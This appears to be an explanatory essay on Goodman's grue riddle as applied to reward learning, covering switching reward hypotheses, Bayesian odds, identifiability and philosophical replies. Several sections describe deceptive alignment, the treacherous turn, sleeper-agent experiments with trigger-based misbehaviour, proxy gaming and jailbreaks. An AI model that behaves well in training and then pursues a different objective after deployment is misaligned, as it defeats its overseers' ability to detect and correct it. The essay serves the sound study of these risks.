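# Reward hypotheses that fit the training data and diverge later: Goodman's grue problem in reward learning

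## Goodman's grue and the learning of rewards

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman posed the new riddle of induction in the 1940s and 1950s. The riddle is that any set of observations fits many general claims, including some that disagree about what comes next. Goodman's best-known example uses emeralds and an invented colour word, grue. Engineers meet the same problem when they let an artificial system learn its objective from data. A record of good behaviour fits the objective they intended, but it fits equally well an objective that matches theirs until some date or event and then diverges. The blog post *AI Sleeper Agents* credits the computer scientist Scott Aaronson with the comparison between grue and AI training.

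### Green, grue and bleen

Goodman's first version used marbles instead of emeralds. In *A Query on Confirmation* (1946), he imagined drawing one marble a day from a bowl for ninety-nine days, ending on VE day, and getting a red marble each time. The natural prediction is that the hundredth will also be red. He then defined a predicate S, which applies to red marbles drawn by VE day and to marbles of any other colour drawn later. All ninety-nine marbles are both red and S. If ninety-nine instances of a property support predicting a hundredth, these draws support predicting a red marble and, just as strongly, a marble of some other colour, even though nobody expects the other colour. Goodman called predicates like "red", whose past instances do support predictions, "projectible", and asked for a general rule that separates them from predicates like S. He wrote that people evidently have criteria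 for this, but that the criteria "so far seem to have escaped discovery and formulation".

Goodman introduced the emerald example in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Let T be the start of 1 January 2030. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* defines a thing as grue if someone examines it before T and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. A thing is bleen if someone examines it before T and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green.

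| | Someone examines it before 2030 | Nobody examines it before 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| A green stone | green and grue | green and bleen |
| A blue stone | blue and bleen | blue and grue |

Suppose that a gemmologist's notebook records only green emeralds, all examined before T. Every one of them is also grue, because for an emerald examined before T, "this emerald is green" is true exactly when "this emerald is grue" is true. The notebook therefore fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", however many entries it has. The two generalisations differ about the first emerald examined after T, which will be green if all emeralds are green and blue if all emeralds are grue.

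This does not require any stone to change colour, since a blue emerald dug up in 2031 may have been blue for millions of years. Other writers use a simpler version in which emeralds do change. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) has them green before 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards, and in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) put the change in 2020. Emeralds are still green after 2020, which rules out the hypothesis in Hutter's example but none of those with a later date.

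A date isn't essential either. Goodman noted in 1946 that "S" could also mean "red, unless it is marble number one hundred, in which case not red", where the numbers are only names. Any feature that is absent from the cases so far but present in some future case can replace T.

Goodman's grue problem differs from the older problem of induction, though the two are easy to confuse. David Hume argued in 1739 that past regularities do not by themselves justify predictions about the future. Goodman thought it was a mistake to demand such a justification, since deduction could not meet that demand either. His own problem remains even if we grant the premise Hume found missing, that the future will resemble the past. A blue emerald in 2030 would resemble earlier ones in being grue, and a green emerald would resemble them in being green, so the premise gives no guidance until someone specifies which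 resemblances count.

Goodman's question is why some generalisations gain support from their instances and others do not. In his ordinary examples, one piece of copper that conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but one man in a room who is a third son does not support the claim that every man in the room is. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, draws a similar contrast with Hume, saying that we may well have to live without justified expectations about the future, but the new riddle would remain a problem about science. Goodman's answer appealed to "entrenchment", a predicate's record of use in past predictions, and philosophers have offered many others.

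### Rewards, policies and episodes

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, and training adjusts it so that it collects more reward. The reward function assigns a number to each state of the environment, or to each pair of a state and an action. A policy is the rule that selects an action in each state, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a single game. Van Roy (2025) uses chess as the easy case in the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, with a reward of 1 for a winning position, −1 for a losing one and 0 for every other.

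Few tasks are that easy to write down. According to the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, researchers used to pretend that "a reward function falls from the sky" and have since moved to learning the function from people.

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a person's recorded behaviour and looks for a reward function which that behaviour would maximise. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the most far-reaching form of this idea, in which a system infers an explicit utility function from human behaviour and then maximises it. Many reward functions fit the same demonstrations, even without counting grue-like ones that depend on the date. For example, if the reward is zero everywhere, every course of action maximises it, so the all-zero function fits any demonstration perfectly.

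People can also compare. In a method that Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, a person looks at two stretches of behaviour, h and h′, and picks the better one. Van Roy gives the usual assumption about how such choices depend on reward:

P(the person picks h) = σ(r(h) − r(h′)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here r(h) is the sum of the rewards along h. Two stretches with equal sums each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a stretch whose sum is larger by 2 has a chance of about 88%. Training adjusts the reward function r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses r only at the states and actions that occur in the recorded stretches, so two reward functions that agree on those fit the choices equally well, even if they differ elsewhere.

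Even within the record, a choice can have more than one explanation. Van Roy describes an experiment by Christiano's group with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. The group fitted a reward function to people's comparisons and trained a policy on it, but the policy stalled at the top of the ladder. Van Roy argues that this happened because human choices reflect expected future reward as well as present reward. Someone who cares only about the key will still prefer a clip that ends higher up the ladder, and the fitted function assigned reward to the climb itself.

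The remaining source is a reward signal, a stream of numbers the agent gets as it acts, such as game scores, software test results or user ratings. The learner receives these numbers but not the rule that generates them. Designers can also combine sources. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* quotes a proposal in which signals from the environment supply the reward and users' reported satisfaction adjusts how the system selects and combines those signals.

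### A reward model and a policy's objective

"Learning a reward" can mean two things, and the riddle applies to both. Engineers can fit a reward model, a separate function that assigns a number to a stretch of behaviour. A policy can also acquire an objective through training, even if it contains no such function. Training shapes the policy to act in ways that earned reward, and if its behaviour in new situations is best explained as pursuing some goal, that goal is its learned objective. Nobody specified this objective, and it may differ from the reward function used in training.

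Researchers call the second kind of failure goal misgeneralization. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* describes it as a system pursuing a goal that matched the intended one in the training situations but differs from it in some later ones. This can happen in any learning system, with or without reinforcement learning; one of the post's cases is Gopher, a language model that asks redundant questions after seeing a few worked examples. In specification gaming, by contrast, the stated reward was wrong to begin with, and the system scores well on it in ways its designers never meant. Even if engineers fit a reward model that equals the intended reward everywhere, a policy trained on it could have an objective that matches that reward only on the training episodes.

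### What the data do to the probabilities

Bayes' theorem makes the difficulty exact. It relates a hypothesis's probability before the data, called the prior, to its probability afterwards, called the posterior. Each posterior is the prior multiplied by the likelihood, which is the probability that the hypothesis gives to the data, and then rescaled so that the posteriors of all the hypotheses add up to 1.

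Suppose a warehouse robot sorts parcels. Its designers intend a reward function R that assigns 1 to a parcel on the shelf listed on its label and 0 to a parcel anywhere else. Another function, R′, assigns 1 to a parcel on a wrong shelf and 0 to one on the right shelf. The robot shelves n parcels correctly before 2030 and receives a reward of 1 each time. The priors in this table are invented.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood, n = 5 | Posterior, n = 5 | Posterior, n = 20 |
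|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reward is R throughout | 0.60 | 1 | 0.846 | 0.857 |
| The reward is R until 2030, then R′ | 0.10 | 1 | 0.141 | 0.143 |
| A coin toss decides each reward | 0.30 | 1/32 | 0.013 | below 0.000001 |

The data almost rule out the coin toss, but they leave the odds between the other two hypotheses at 6 to 1, where they started. The hypothesis with the switch gets a share of the probability that the coin toss loses. Its probability therefore rises towards one in seven as the robot shelves more parcels correctly, and no number of correctly shelved parcels before 2030 will lower it.

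In *No Model, No Inference*, Sober derives the general result for emeralds. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both entail that the stones examined so far are green, so each has a likelihood of 1. Both therefore become more probable, and green gains more only if it had the higher prior. Goodman held that instances do not confirm the grue generalisation at all, but on Sober's account they do, if confirming a claim means raising its probability. Sober doesn't conclude that green is favoured, because he thinks a prior that only reports how confident someone feels is autobiography, and he doesn't see how anyone could assign an objective one before the evidence is in.

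### From emeralds to trained networks

For a trained system, the natural place for T is the end of training. *Deceptive Alignment* uses a toy case in which a robot goes through two training episodes and then three deployment episodes, and its parameters change only after the training episodes. If a system's objective first departs from R during deployment, when people are using the system, training can no longer correct it. Placing T at the end of training is close to Goodman's original wording, which divides the examined stones from the unexamined. Aaronson's version is closer to a reward that changes on a calendar date.

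A model may also have situational awareness, meaning that it knows it is a model and whether people are currently training, testing or using it. A policy with this knowledge can behave differently in training and deployment without relying on a date. Situational awareness also makes possible another danger, the treacherous turn, in which a system with one unchanging goal behaves well until misbehaving no longer puts that goal at risk.

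In place of an explicit prior, a neural network has an inductive bias, the tendency of its learning procedure to settle on some of the solutions that fit the data and not on others. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* describes a simple example in which researchers train a network to distinguish two classes of image that differ in both colour and shape, then test it on the same shapes with the colours swapped. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape work equally well in training, but the trained network always sorts by colour.

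People have biases of this kind too. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), green things strike us as alike because recognising them, unlike recognising grue things, was useful to our ancestors. Networks don't share this evolutionary history, and some of the features that image classifiers rely on make no sense to human observers. Green seeming the obvious choice to us is therefore weak evidence about what a network will learn.

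The odds of 6 to 1 in the parcel example were made up. For a real learner, the training data cannot set the corresponding odds, so something else must. This leaves open what that is and how strongly it favours the intended objective.

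## Objectives that switch, and why training data cannot exclude them

A switching hypothesis combines the intended reward R with a different reward R′ and a switch condition C, which is false in all the training data. Write s for a state, a for an action and t for the time, and call the hypothesis G, for grue:

G(s, a, t) = R(s, a) if C is false, and R′(s, a) if C is true.

Goodman's puzzle has the same form. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, write it using functions of two inputs, the time t and a number e that is 1 for an emerald and 0 for a sapphire. The output is 1 for green and 0 for blue. The intended function is f(t, e) = e, and the grue function is e before a fixed time T and 1 − e from T onwards.

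Suppose the designers of a household robot intend R, which gives 1 point for each room the robot cleans, while R′ gives 1 point for each room it floods. C is always false in the flats where the robot trains, so G also rewards it only for cleaning.

### Dates, deployment and triggers

C can be a date or an episode number. Flooding might start to earn points on 1 January 2030, or in the robot's 10,001st episode. A network can compute C only if its inputs include a clock, a counter or some other clue to the date.

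C can also be deployment, meaning here that the robot works for a customer. No sensor detects this directly, so a learned objective would have to rely on signs of it, such as unfamiliar furniture or the absence of engineers. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) coins the word "saferous" for such cases, meaning safe while some predicate E holds and dangerous otherwise. If E holds throughout training but not at deployment, engineers who train a system on safe responses have equally trained it on saferous ones.

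Finally, C can be a trigger, a feature that some inputs have and others lack. Aaronson, Lee and Li imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs in photos, where the top-left pixel of every training photo happens to be red. One function that fits the training photos gives the right answer when that pixel is red and the wrong answer when it is yellow. They note that a network can represent this function almost as easily as the intended one. For the robot, the trigger could be a yellow doormat, if every training flat had a red one. People can also set off triggers on purpose. Ebtekar and colleagues think that most jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to answer requests it was trained to refuse, work by making some such E false.

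These cases have the same form if the state description includes the clock reading, the owner of the flat and the colour of the doormat. G is then an ordinary function of state and action that differs from R only in states the robot never visited in training.

### Why the odds stay put

Let D be the training data. Bayes' theorem gives the odds between the two hypotheses as

P(R | D) / P(G | D) = [P(D | R) / P(D | G)] × [P(R) / P(G)].

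If R and G are observationally equivalent, meaning that they give D the same probability, the first factor on the right is 1. The posterior odds then equal the prior odds however large D is, as with the parcel robot. This holds even if the data are noisy, because the two likelihoods only have to be equal, not 1 as they were for the robot.

People's comparisons are noisy, so they make a better test. Suppose someone watches two clips of the household robot, both recorded in 2029. In clip A it cleans three rooms. In clip B it cleans one room and floods two. R gives A 3 points and B 1 point. If C is 1 January 2030, G gives the same totals, since both clips are from before the switch. Under the rule in the previous section, known as the Bradley-Terry formula, the person picks A with probability σ(2), or 0.881, on either hypothesis. Under a third hypothesis, on which the clips are equally good,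 the probability is 0.5. The priors are invented.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of picking A | Posterior after 9 picks of A in 10 | Posterior after 88 picks of A in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.80 | 0.881 | 0.948 | 0.952 |
| G | 0.04 | 0.881 | 0.047 | 0.048 |
| The clips are equally good | 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.005 | below 0.000001 |

The odds of R over G stay at 20 to 1 throughout, even when the person occasionally picks B, because that pick has a probability of 0.119 under both hypotheses. The odds change only when the clips come from 2030. G then gives A nothing and B 2 points, so a person who judges by G would pick A with a probability of 0.119, compared with 0.881 under R. A single pick of A therefore multiplies the odds by 0.881/0.119, about 7.4, which raises them to about 148 to 1. But by then the switch date has passed, and a robot that had learned G would already be flooding rooms.

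Neural networks are not Bayesian reasoners. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, say that a network's inductive bias corresponds only loosely to a prior, and they warn against reading too much into Bayesian results for practical systems. But the conclusion doesn't depend on Bayes' theorem. Suppose one company wants R and another wants G. They collect identical records before 2030, so if they use the same learning procedure, they get the same robot, which is wrong for at least one of them. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that this holds for any algorithm that depends only on the training data, however well it fits them.

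They also count the alternatives. Suppose a function has n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and a learner has seen its value at m inputs. Then k^(n−m) functions fit, and each possible value at an unseen input comes from exactly one in k of them. In their example, the inputs and outputs are the numbers from 0 to 18, and the learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations. One is f(x) = x, which gives 0 at 0, and another is x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) modulo 19, which gives 9 at 0. A learner that starts with equal confidence in every function will still give each answer a 1 in 19 chance at any unseen input. Experience with earlier learning problems does not solve this, because predicting which function comes up next is itself a learning problem to which the same count applies.

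### No amount of the same data is enough

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that even infinite data can leave the reward undetermined. They suppose that people compare every pair of complete runs so often that the exact probability of each choice is known. Two ambiguities remain. One is potential shaping, which does not affect the best course of action and comes up again below. The other is a "mask" of unreachable transitions, where the reward can take any value because no run can reach them. Their theorems do not mention dates, but they apply to rewards that change on a date once the clock is part of the state. If every training run ends before 2030, every step in 2030 is masked, and R′ can be any function.

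The mask shrinks if people can also compare clips that start in arbitrary states, such as staged clips in which the clock reads 2030. Skalse and colleagues prove that only the rewards of physically impossible transitions then remain undetermined. This is a theoretical limit, and it assumes that somebody thought to stage those clips. They say that when the situations a system can reach in use are very different from those in training, the learned reward depends mostly on the learner's inductive bias.

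Learning theory's classic guarantees about unseen cases assume that training and test cases come from the same distribution. Aaronson and colleagues prove a version for two different distributions. Let ε be the error rate the designers will accept, and let ρ be the smallest ratio of training probability to deployment probability among all events that make up at least a share ε of deployment. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the number of training examples the theorem requires is proportional to 1/(ερ). If some such event is a hundred times rarer in training than in deployment, the designers need roughly a hundred times more data. If it never occurs in training, ρ is zero and no number of examples is enough.

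Situations after the switch never occur in training, so any guarantee about them requires an added assumption. Aaronson and his co-authors assume sparsity, meaning that the right hypothesis depends on few features of the input. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) presents a framework in which a learner meets some of its designers' requirements and has to satisfy the rest. Its guarantees also depend on what the designers assume about how the two sets of requirements are related.

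### How grue entered the debate about AI

Writers on machine learning used Goodman's riddle before it entered the debate about AI objectives. *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (2019) uses grue to explain how induction can fail a learning system, and names Occam's razor as learning theory's answer. In his talk *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson (2023) compared the riddle with deceptive alignment, in which a system with some other goal performs well in training because doing so serves that goal later. He called grue a "much simpler scenario" that the learning theory of the 1980s already could not handle. In a later talk, *Theory and AI Alignment*, he argued that alignment can be seen as a problem of generalising beyond the training distribution. Any model a reputable company releases will presumably have said in testing that it wants to be helpful, so what matters is whether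 it acts that way after deployment.

In his January 2024 essay *AI Sleeper Agents*, the blogger Scott Alexander applies the comparison to an experiment in which researchers deliberately trained language models to misbehave on a cue, and ordinary safety training failed to remove the behaviour. He asks us to imagine people who start out believing that grass is grue. Every photograph and spectrophotometer reading they take before 2030 fits their belief as well as it fits ours, so nothing they see before then will change their minds. Similarly, if a model starts with the rule "be nice unless the trigger word appears", training examples without the trigger word fit that rule and so don't correct it.

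He supports this with a point he credits to another blogger, Nostalgebraist, that the order in which a large model gets its training data makes little difference. Teaching a model to be racist towards Italians, and then giving it anti-racist lessons that never mention Italians, should therefore have the same result as a single anti-racist course that makes an exception for Italians. Nobody would expect the exception to vanish in the second case.

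The odds formula supports Alexander, but data from before the switch preserve any initial belief in G, whether strong or weak, so the outcome depends on what real systems believe at the start. Alexander thinks, with decent reason, that the systems observed so far mostly do not start with grue-like beliefs. A model that learns on a Wednesday not to endorse racist statements also declines to endorse them on a Thursday, in Spanish or in capital letters. If models did not generalise like this, nobody could train them at all. However, such observations only count against switch conditions that somebody has tried, and nobody can observe how a model behaves after deployment before deploying it. Alexander quotes Evan Hubinger, the experiment's lead author, who accepts that models might never become deceptive but says that the only grounds for thinking so are arguments about inductive bias.

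### Demonstrators who plan past the switch

So far, R and G have been equivalent because they assign the same rewards to everything in the record. When the data are demonstrations, matching rewards are not enough to make them equivalent, because someone who plans ahead may act differently today depending on what will earn reward after the switch. If they do, their actions today are evidence about R′. The following two-day example is an original derivation with invented numbers.

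Suppose engineers want to infer a reward from a demonstrator who does housework on 31 December 2029 and 1 January 2030, but they record only the first day. The demonstrator has one tank of water, enough to clean one room or flood three, and cannot refill it. A point of reward on the second day counts for 0.9 of a point on the first.

| | Clean a room on 31 December | Keep the water for 1 January |
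|---|---|---|
| Total if the reward is R | 1 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Total if the reward is G | 1 | 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 |

On 31 December R and G give the same points for every action, yet a demonstrator who maximises R cleans that day and one who maximises G saves the water. If the demonstrator cleans, the engineers can reject G before the switch. Cleaning by an imperfect demonstrator is weaker evidence against G. If the chance of cleaning follows the same σ formula, applied to the difference between the totals, it is σ(0.1), or 0.525, under R and σ(−1.7), or 0.154, under G. Each demonstrator who cleans then multiplies the odds in favour of R by about 3.4, and five who all clean multiply them by about 450.

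R and G become equivalent again if the demonstrator cares only about the current day, since cleaning then earns 1 point and keeping the water earns 0 under both hypotheses. So demonstrations normally leave the odds between R and G unchanged only if the two agree on everything recorded and no planning horizon crosses T. The second condition would not be needed if a tap refilled the tank overnight. Nothing done in December would then affect what was possible in January, so even a far-sighted demonstrator would clean on 31 December under either hypothesis.

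Because of discounting, a future switch affects behaviour in practice only when it is near. Saving the water for flooding is worth 3 × 0.9^k when the switch is k days away, which falls below 1 when k reaches 11. A perfect demonstrator recorded on or before 21 December therefore cleans at once under both R and G. An imperfect demonstrator's probability of cleaning at once still differs slightly between R and G, but a hundred days before the switch the difference is far too small to detect.

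A defender of G could also adjust it by having R′ deduct 2 points for starting 1 January with a full tank. Keeping the water is then worth 0.9 × (3 − 2) = 0.9, as it is under R, so the December demonstrations fit both hypotheses equally well. Skalse and colleagues mention the general possibility that the reward can be almost anything in states an optimal demonstrator never visits, although it may have to "compensate" on the way into those states so that going there does not become attractive. Planning past T thus excludes many switching hypotheses but leaves some more elaborate ones.

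Whether this affects comparisons depends on how people judge the clips. The Bradley-Terry formula counts only the reward inside each clip. But the people who compared clips of *Montezuma's Revenge* seem to have favoured those that brought the player nearer to the key. If viewers of the robot judge a December clip by what it makes possible in January, their choices also carry information about R′. The issue does not arise with a reward signal, because each number depends only on the step that produced it. Much training also consists of short episodes. If an episode lasts ten minutes and nobody involved cares about anything beyond it, no horizon reaches the switch.

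### Rewards that differ without changing the behaviour

Data also fail to determine rewards for other reasons, some of them harmless. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. This set always contains more than one function. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) includes a numerical example in which the learner knows the optimal policy and the workings of the environment perfectly, yet finds a reward that closely reproduces the policy but differs from the true reward.

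The simplest variation is scale. A robot that earns 2 points per clean room has the same best plan as one that earns 1. These two rewards can be told apart from noisy comparisons but not from error-free ones. If doubling the points turns a difference of 2 into a difference of 4, the chance that a person who sometimes makes mistakes picks the better clip rises from 88% to 98%. Someone who never makes a mistake picks the better clip every time on either scale.

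Potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal, though the reason is less obvious. It takes any function Φ that assigns a number to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a move from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor (0.9 in the previous example). If Φ is 1 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall, the robot gets an extra 0.9 for entering the kitchen and loses 1 for leaving it. If it leaves on the next step, that loss is discounted to 0.9 and cancels the gain. The extra terms cancel in this way along any route.

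This cancellation depends on the discount factor. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that two rewards that are equivalent under one factor may not be equivalent under another. If the robot gets the same extra rewards for the kitchen but discounts by 0.8, each visit brings 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, so it gains reward by walking in and out all day. With the discount factor fixed, scaling and shaping never matter to the designers because, unlike a switching hypothesis, they would not make the robot behave differently after some date.

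The all-zero reward fits any demonstration. According to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a learner guaranteed to recognise it would have to get some other rewards wrong, because an agent whose reward is always zero may happen to act as if it were pursuing one of them.

### Proxies

A proxy is a feature that correlated with the intended one during training. Ebtekar and colleagues cite image classifiers that distinguish water birds from land birds by whether there is water in the background. Everitt and Hutter imagine a reward predictor that has learned from books that happiness is good but cannot distinguish a real smile from a fake one, so the agent persuades its supervisor to have a smile painted on. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, and the trained agents ran to that end when the coin was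 elsewhere. None of these systems switches from one rule to another. The bird classifier, for example, checks every photo for water, and it would have failed in training too if the training data had included a photo of a duck on a lawn.

The formula for G does not distinguish switching hypotheses from proxies. Any function that agrees with R on the data and differs elsewhere is equal to R until some C holds, if C is allowed to be "the bird is not in its usual surroundings". A switching hypothesis differs from a proxy in that it contains two different rules and a test that chooses between them. More varied training data, such as photos of ducks on lawns, will expose a proxy, but it will expose a switch only if it happens to make C true. If C is the arrival of a future date, no variety of data will do that unless the system can be fooled about the date.

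### Rewards that should change with time

Forbidding rewards that refer to time would also exclude good objectives. The household robot's owners may want it to clear snow in January and water the garden in July, and to stop cleaning the study at night once a baby sleeps there. If a law bans a certain bleach from 1 January 2030, the intended reward for using that bleach has exactly the form of G, date included, and a robot that kept using it after that date would have learned the wrong objective.

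Time-dependent rewards are also routine in the mathematics. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies tasks that last a fixed number of steps, where the policy and the reward may change from step to step. It uses an earlier result about agents rewarded for keeping their choices varied. For any policy that gives every action some probability at each step, and any assignment of values to states and times that ends at zero, exactly one time-indexed reward makes that policy optimal with those values. Banning time-indexed rewards would therefore leave much ordinary behaviour with no reward function to explain it.

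The ban on dates would also miss hypotheses that switch on something else, such as a yellow doormat. Its defenders could reply that the legitimate rewards don't need dates, because "clear snow when there is snow" is a constant reward over states that include the weather, and "obey the law in force" covers the bleach case. But "flood the rooms when the doormat is yellow" is also constant over states that include the doormat, so whether a reward counts as switching seems to depend on the features used to describe the world.

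## Whether "gerrymandered" depends on the language of description

Goodman argued that no rule about the form of a definition can exclude predicates like grue, because whether a definition looks gerrymandered depends on the words we start with. The usual first objection to grue is that it looks gerrymandered. Its definition joins two unrelated conditions and mentions a date, while "green" seems to do neither. A reward function that rewards cleaning until 2030 and flooding afterwards looks gerrymandered in the same way. If a rule could capture this impression, a learner could use it, before seeing any data, to discard hypotheses that switch like this.

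### Goodman's symmetry argument

The usual definitions start from green, blue and T: a grue stone is green if someone examines it before T and blue otherwise, and bleen swaps the colours. Now take grue, bleen and T as given instead. The ordinary colours follow from them:

- green = grue if someone examines it before T, and bleen otherwise
- blue = bleen if someone examines it before T, and grue otherwise

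Both pairs of definitions are correct, and they have the same form. Each definition has two clauses and mentions T once. So if grue is suspect because its definition is disjunctive ("either this or that") or mentions a date, someone who grew up using "grue" and "bleen" can make the same complaint about green. Replying that green is basic and grue is artificial assumes what the objection was meant to prove.

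The argument shows that the form of the definition can't make green a better guide to the next emerald than grue, unless something else has already selected the vocabulary. Green could still be the better guide for another reason.

Rewards work the same way. Suppose the household robot "cloods" a room if it cleans it before 2030 or floods it from 2030 onwards, and "fleans" a room if it floods it before 2030 or cleans it from 2030 onwards. The switching hypothesis G can then be stated without mentioning a date, as 1 point for each room clooded. The intended reward R becomes 1 point for each room clooded before 2030 and for each room fleaned from then on. A learner that favoured shorter rules and had clooding and fleaning as its basic categories would choose G.

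In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke posed a similar puzzle about arithmetic. He defined "quus" to give the same answer as "plus" when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, all their answers fit both rules. Kripke, interpreting Wittgenstein, argued that no fact about the person's behaviour or state of mind determines which rule they meant. This is close to asking which objective a trained policy has now, rather than which reward it will receive later. A network at least has definite weights, so engineers can enter 68 and 57 and see what comes out. Kripke replied that machines can break down, so what a machine would output can differ from what its rule requires. Engineers who fear a flood care mostly about the output, but they can't test every input, and a network may be able to tell a staged 2030 from the real one.

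### Entrenchment, names and calendars

Goodman's own answer relied on the history of a word's use instead of its form. People have used "green" in successful predictions for centuries and have never used "grue" that way, so "green" is better entrenched, which in his view makes it projectible. Sober objects that people's use of a word is no evidence about stones, and that a record of usage only describes the past, which cannot by itself favour one prediction about the future. Scorzato doubts that anyone could measure entrenchment. He asks whether an experiment he can repeat at home thousands of times a day should count as much as one that took twenty years to prepare at CERN. He adds that an old theory patched with many exceptions would be better entrenched than a simple new one that replaced it. Goodman's defenders can reply to Sober that the theory describes how people make inductions and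 does not try to justify them. But a network with freshly randomised weights has made no predictions, so it has no entrenched predicates to rely on.

Rudolf Carnap, replying to Goodman in the 1940s, classified predicates by whether their definitions have to name particular individuals, which for him included positions in space and time. "Blue or not warm" names none, so it is purely qualitative. "Identical to object number 7" is purely positional, and "red, but not object number 7" is mixed. Carnap tentatively suggested that purely qualitative predicates are projectible, that purely positional ones are not, and that mixed ones need further study. Grue is mixed because its definition names T, but in a language that takes grue as basic, the definition of green names T instead. Carnap tried to rule out this reversal by requiring basic predicates to be simple, meaning not analyzable any further,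 but a speaker of the grue language would say that grue is simple.

Even if we accept Carnap's vocabulary, his rule classifies rewards as badly as a ban on dates would. The reward that changes when there is a yellow doormat refers to no particular object or time, so it counts as purely qualitative, while the legitimate rule about bleach falls in the doubtful class.

Richard Swinburne asked instead what someone needs to know in order to apply a predicate. A person locked in a cellar without a calendar can see that a stone is green. To tell whether it is grue, they also need to know whether T has passed. Swinburne called green qualitative and grue locational, and held that when the two lead to conflicting predictions, we should trust the qualitative one. His test concerns how we check a predicate, so it still applies even though green can be defined in terms of grue.

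This answers the symmetry argument better than Carnap does, but it depends on the observer's eyes. We can recognise green in the cellar because our eyes respond to wavelength. Suppose a creature's eyes changed at T, so that blue stones then looked to it the way green stones had looked before. It could recognise grue in the cellar but would need a calendar to recognise green. We have good reasons to think that no such creature exists, but they come from biology and physics, not from logic.

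Engineers can remove every clue to the date from the robot's inputs. This excludes rewards that depend on the date, whatever the robot's basic categories are, but it doesn't exclude rewards that depend on the doormat, which the robot can still see.

### Natural kinds and natural properties

W. V. Quine thought that green differs from grue because of similarity. Green emeralds resemble each other and form a natural kind, but being grue does not make a green emerald and a blue one alike. He proposed that green things strike us as alike because noticing this similarity helped our ancestors.

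All our ancestors lived before 2030, so a creature that sorted fruit by grue would have picked the same fruit as one that sorted by green. Evolution therefore could not have favoured either creature for its choices. It could have favoured the eye that is easier to grow, and an eye that responds to wavelength doesn't need a way to track the date. Training likewise cannot favour R or G based on the training data, because both fit it, so any preference a network has between them must come from how easily training can build each one.

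David Lewis held that naturalness is a feature of the world, not of our minds. On his view, some properties, such as mass and charge, are perfectly natural, and others are less natural the longer their definitions are in terms of the perfectly natural ones. Green is therefore more natural than grue whatever language people speak, because a definition of grue has to include definitions of green and blue and add a date. The symmetry argument does not refute this, since Lewis denies that the two vocabularies have equal standing. But the only way he gives to check which properties are natural is to trust our best science, which already uses green-like predicates to make predictions.

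Lewis's view also helps less with rewards than with emeralds. "Clean", "tidy" and "helpful" are very far removed from properties like mass and charge. If the definition of R in physical terms is already enormous, adding a date and a second rule may lengthen it by only a small fraction. Even if R is more natural than G, we would still need a reason to think that training a network favours natural properties.

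### Equal weight for every possibility

Treating all possibilities alike does not avoid the need to choose a vocabulary. *Gruesome predictions* (Neth, 2026) shows why with an example of two emeralds, each green or blue. T falls between the two examinations, so a stone is grue if it is examined first and is green, or examined second and is blue. There are four possible sequences, and three ways to assign equal weight.

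| Sequence | Equal weight for each sequence | Equal weight for each number of green stones | Equal weight for each number of grue stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| green, green | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| green, blue | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| blue, green | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| blue, blue | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Chance that the second is green if the first is | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

If every sequence has the same weight, we learn nothing about the second emerald from the first. Even after 99 green emeralds, the chance that the hundredth is green is still one half. The second approach gives a third each to "both green", "one of each" and "both blue", and divides the middle third between its two sequences. A green stone then makes another green one more likely. The third approach assigns weights in the same way but counts grue stones instead of green ones, so a green stone makes another green one less likely. The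 second and third approaches are equally even-handed, and neither starts with a bias towards green or blue, yet they lead to opposite predictions.

The same table applies to the robot if "green" means that cleaning earns the points on a given day and "blue" means that flooding does. Anyone who argues from a count of the goals an AI system could have also needs a reason to count them one way rather than another.

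Requiring exchangeability does not settle the matter either, because the requirement can be applied to green and blue or to grue and bleen. A prior is exchangeable if the order of the results makes no difference to their probability. With three emeralds, and T after the first, a prior that gives equal weight to each grue count assigns 1/4 to "green, blue, blue" but 1/12 to "blue, blue, green". Both sequences have one green stone and two blue ones, so exchangeability for colours rules that prior out. Exchangeability for grue and bleen likewise rules out equal weight for the colour counts. Equal weight for every sequence satisfies both requirements, but then the emeralds already observed do not change the probabilities for the next one.

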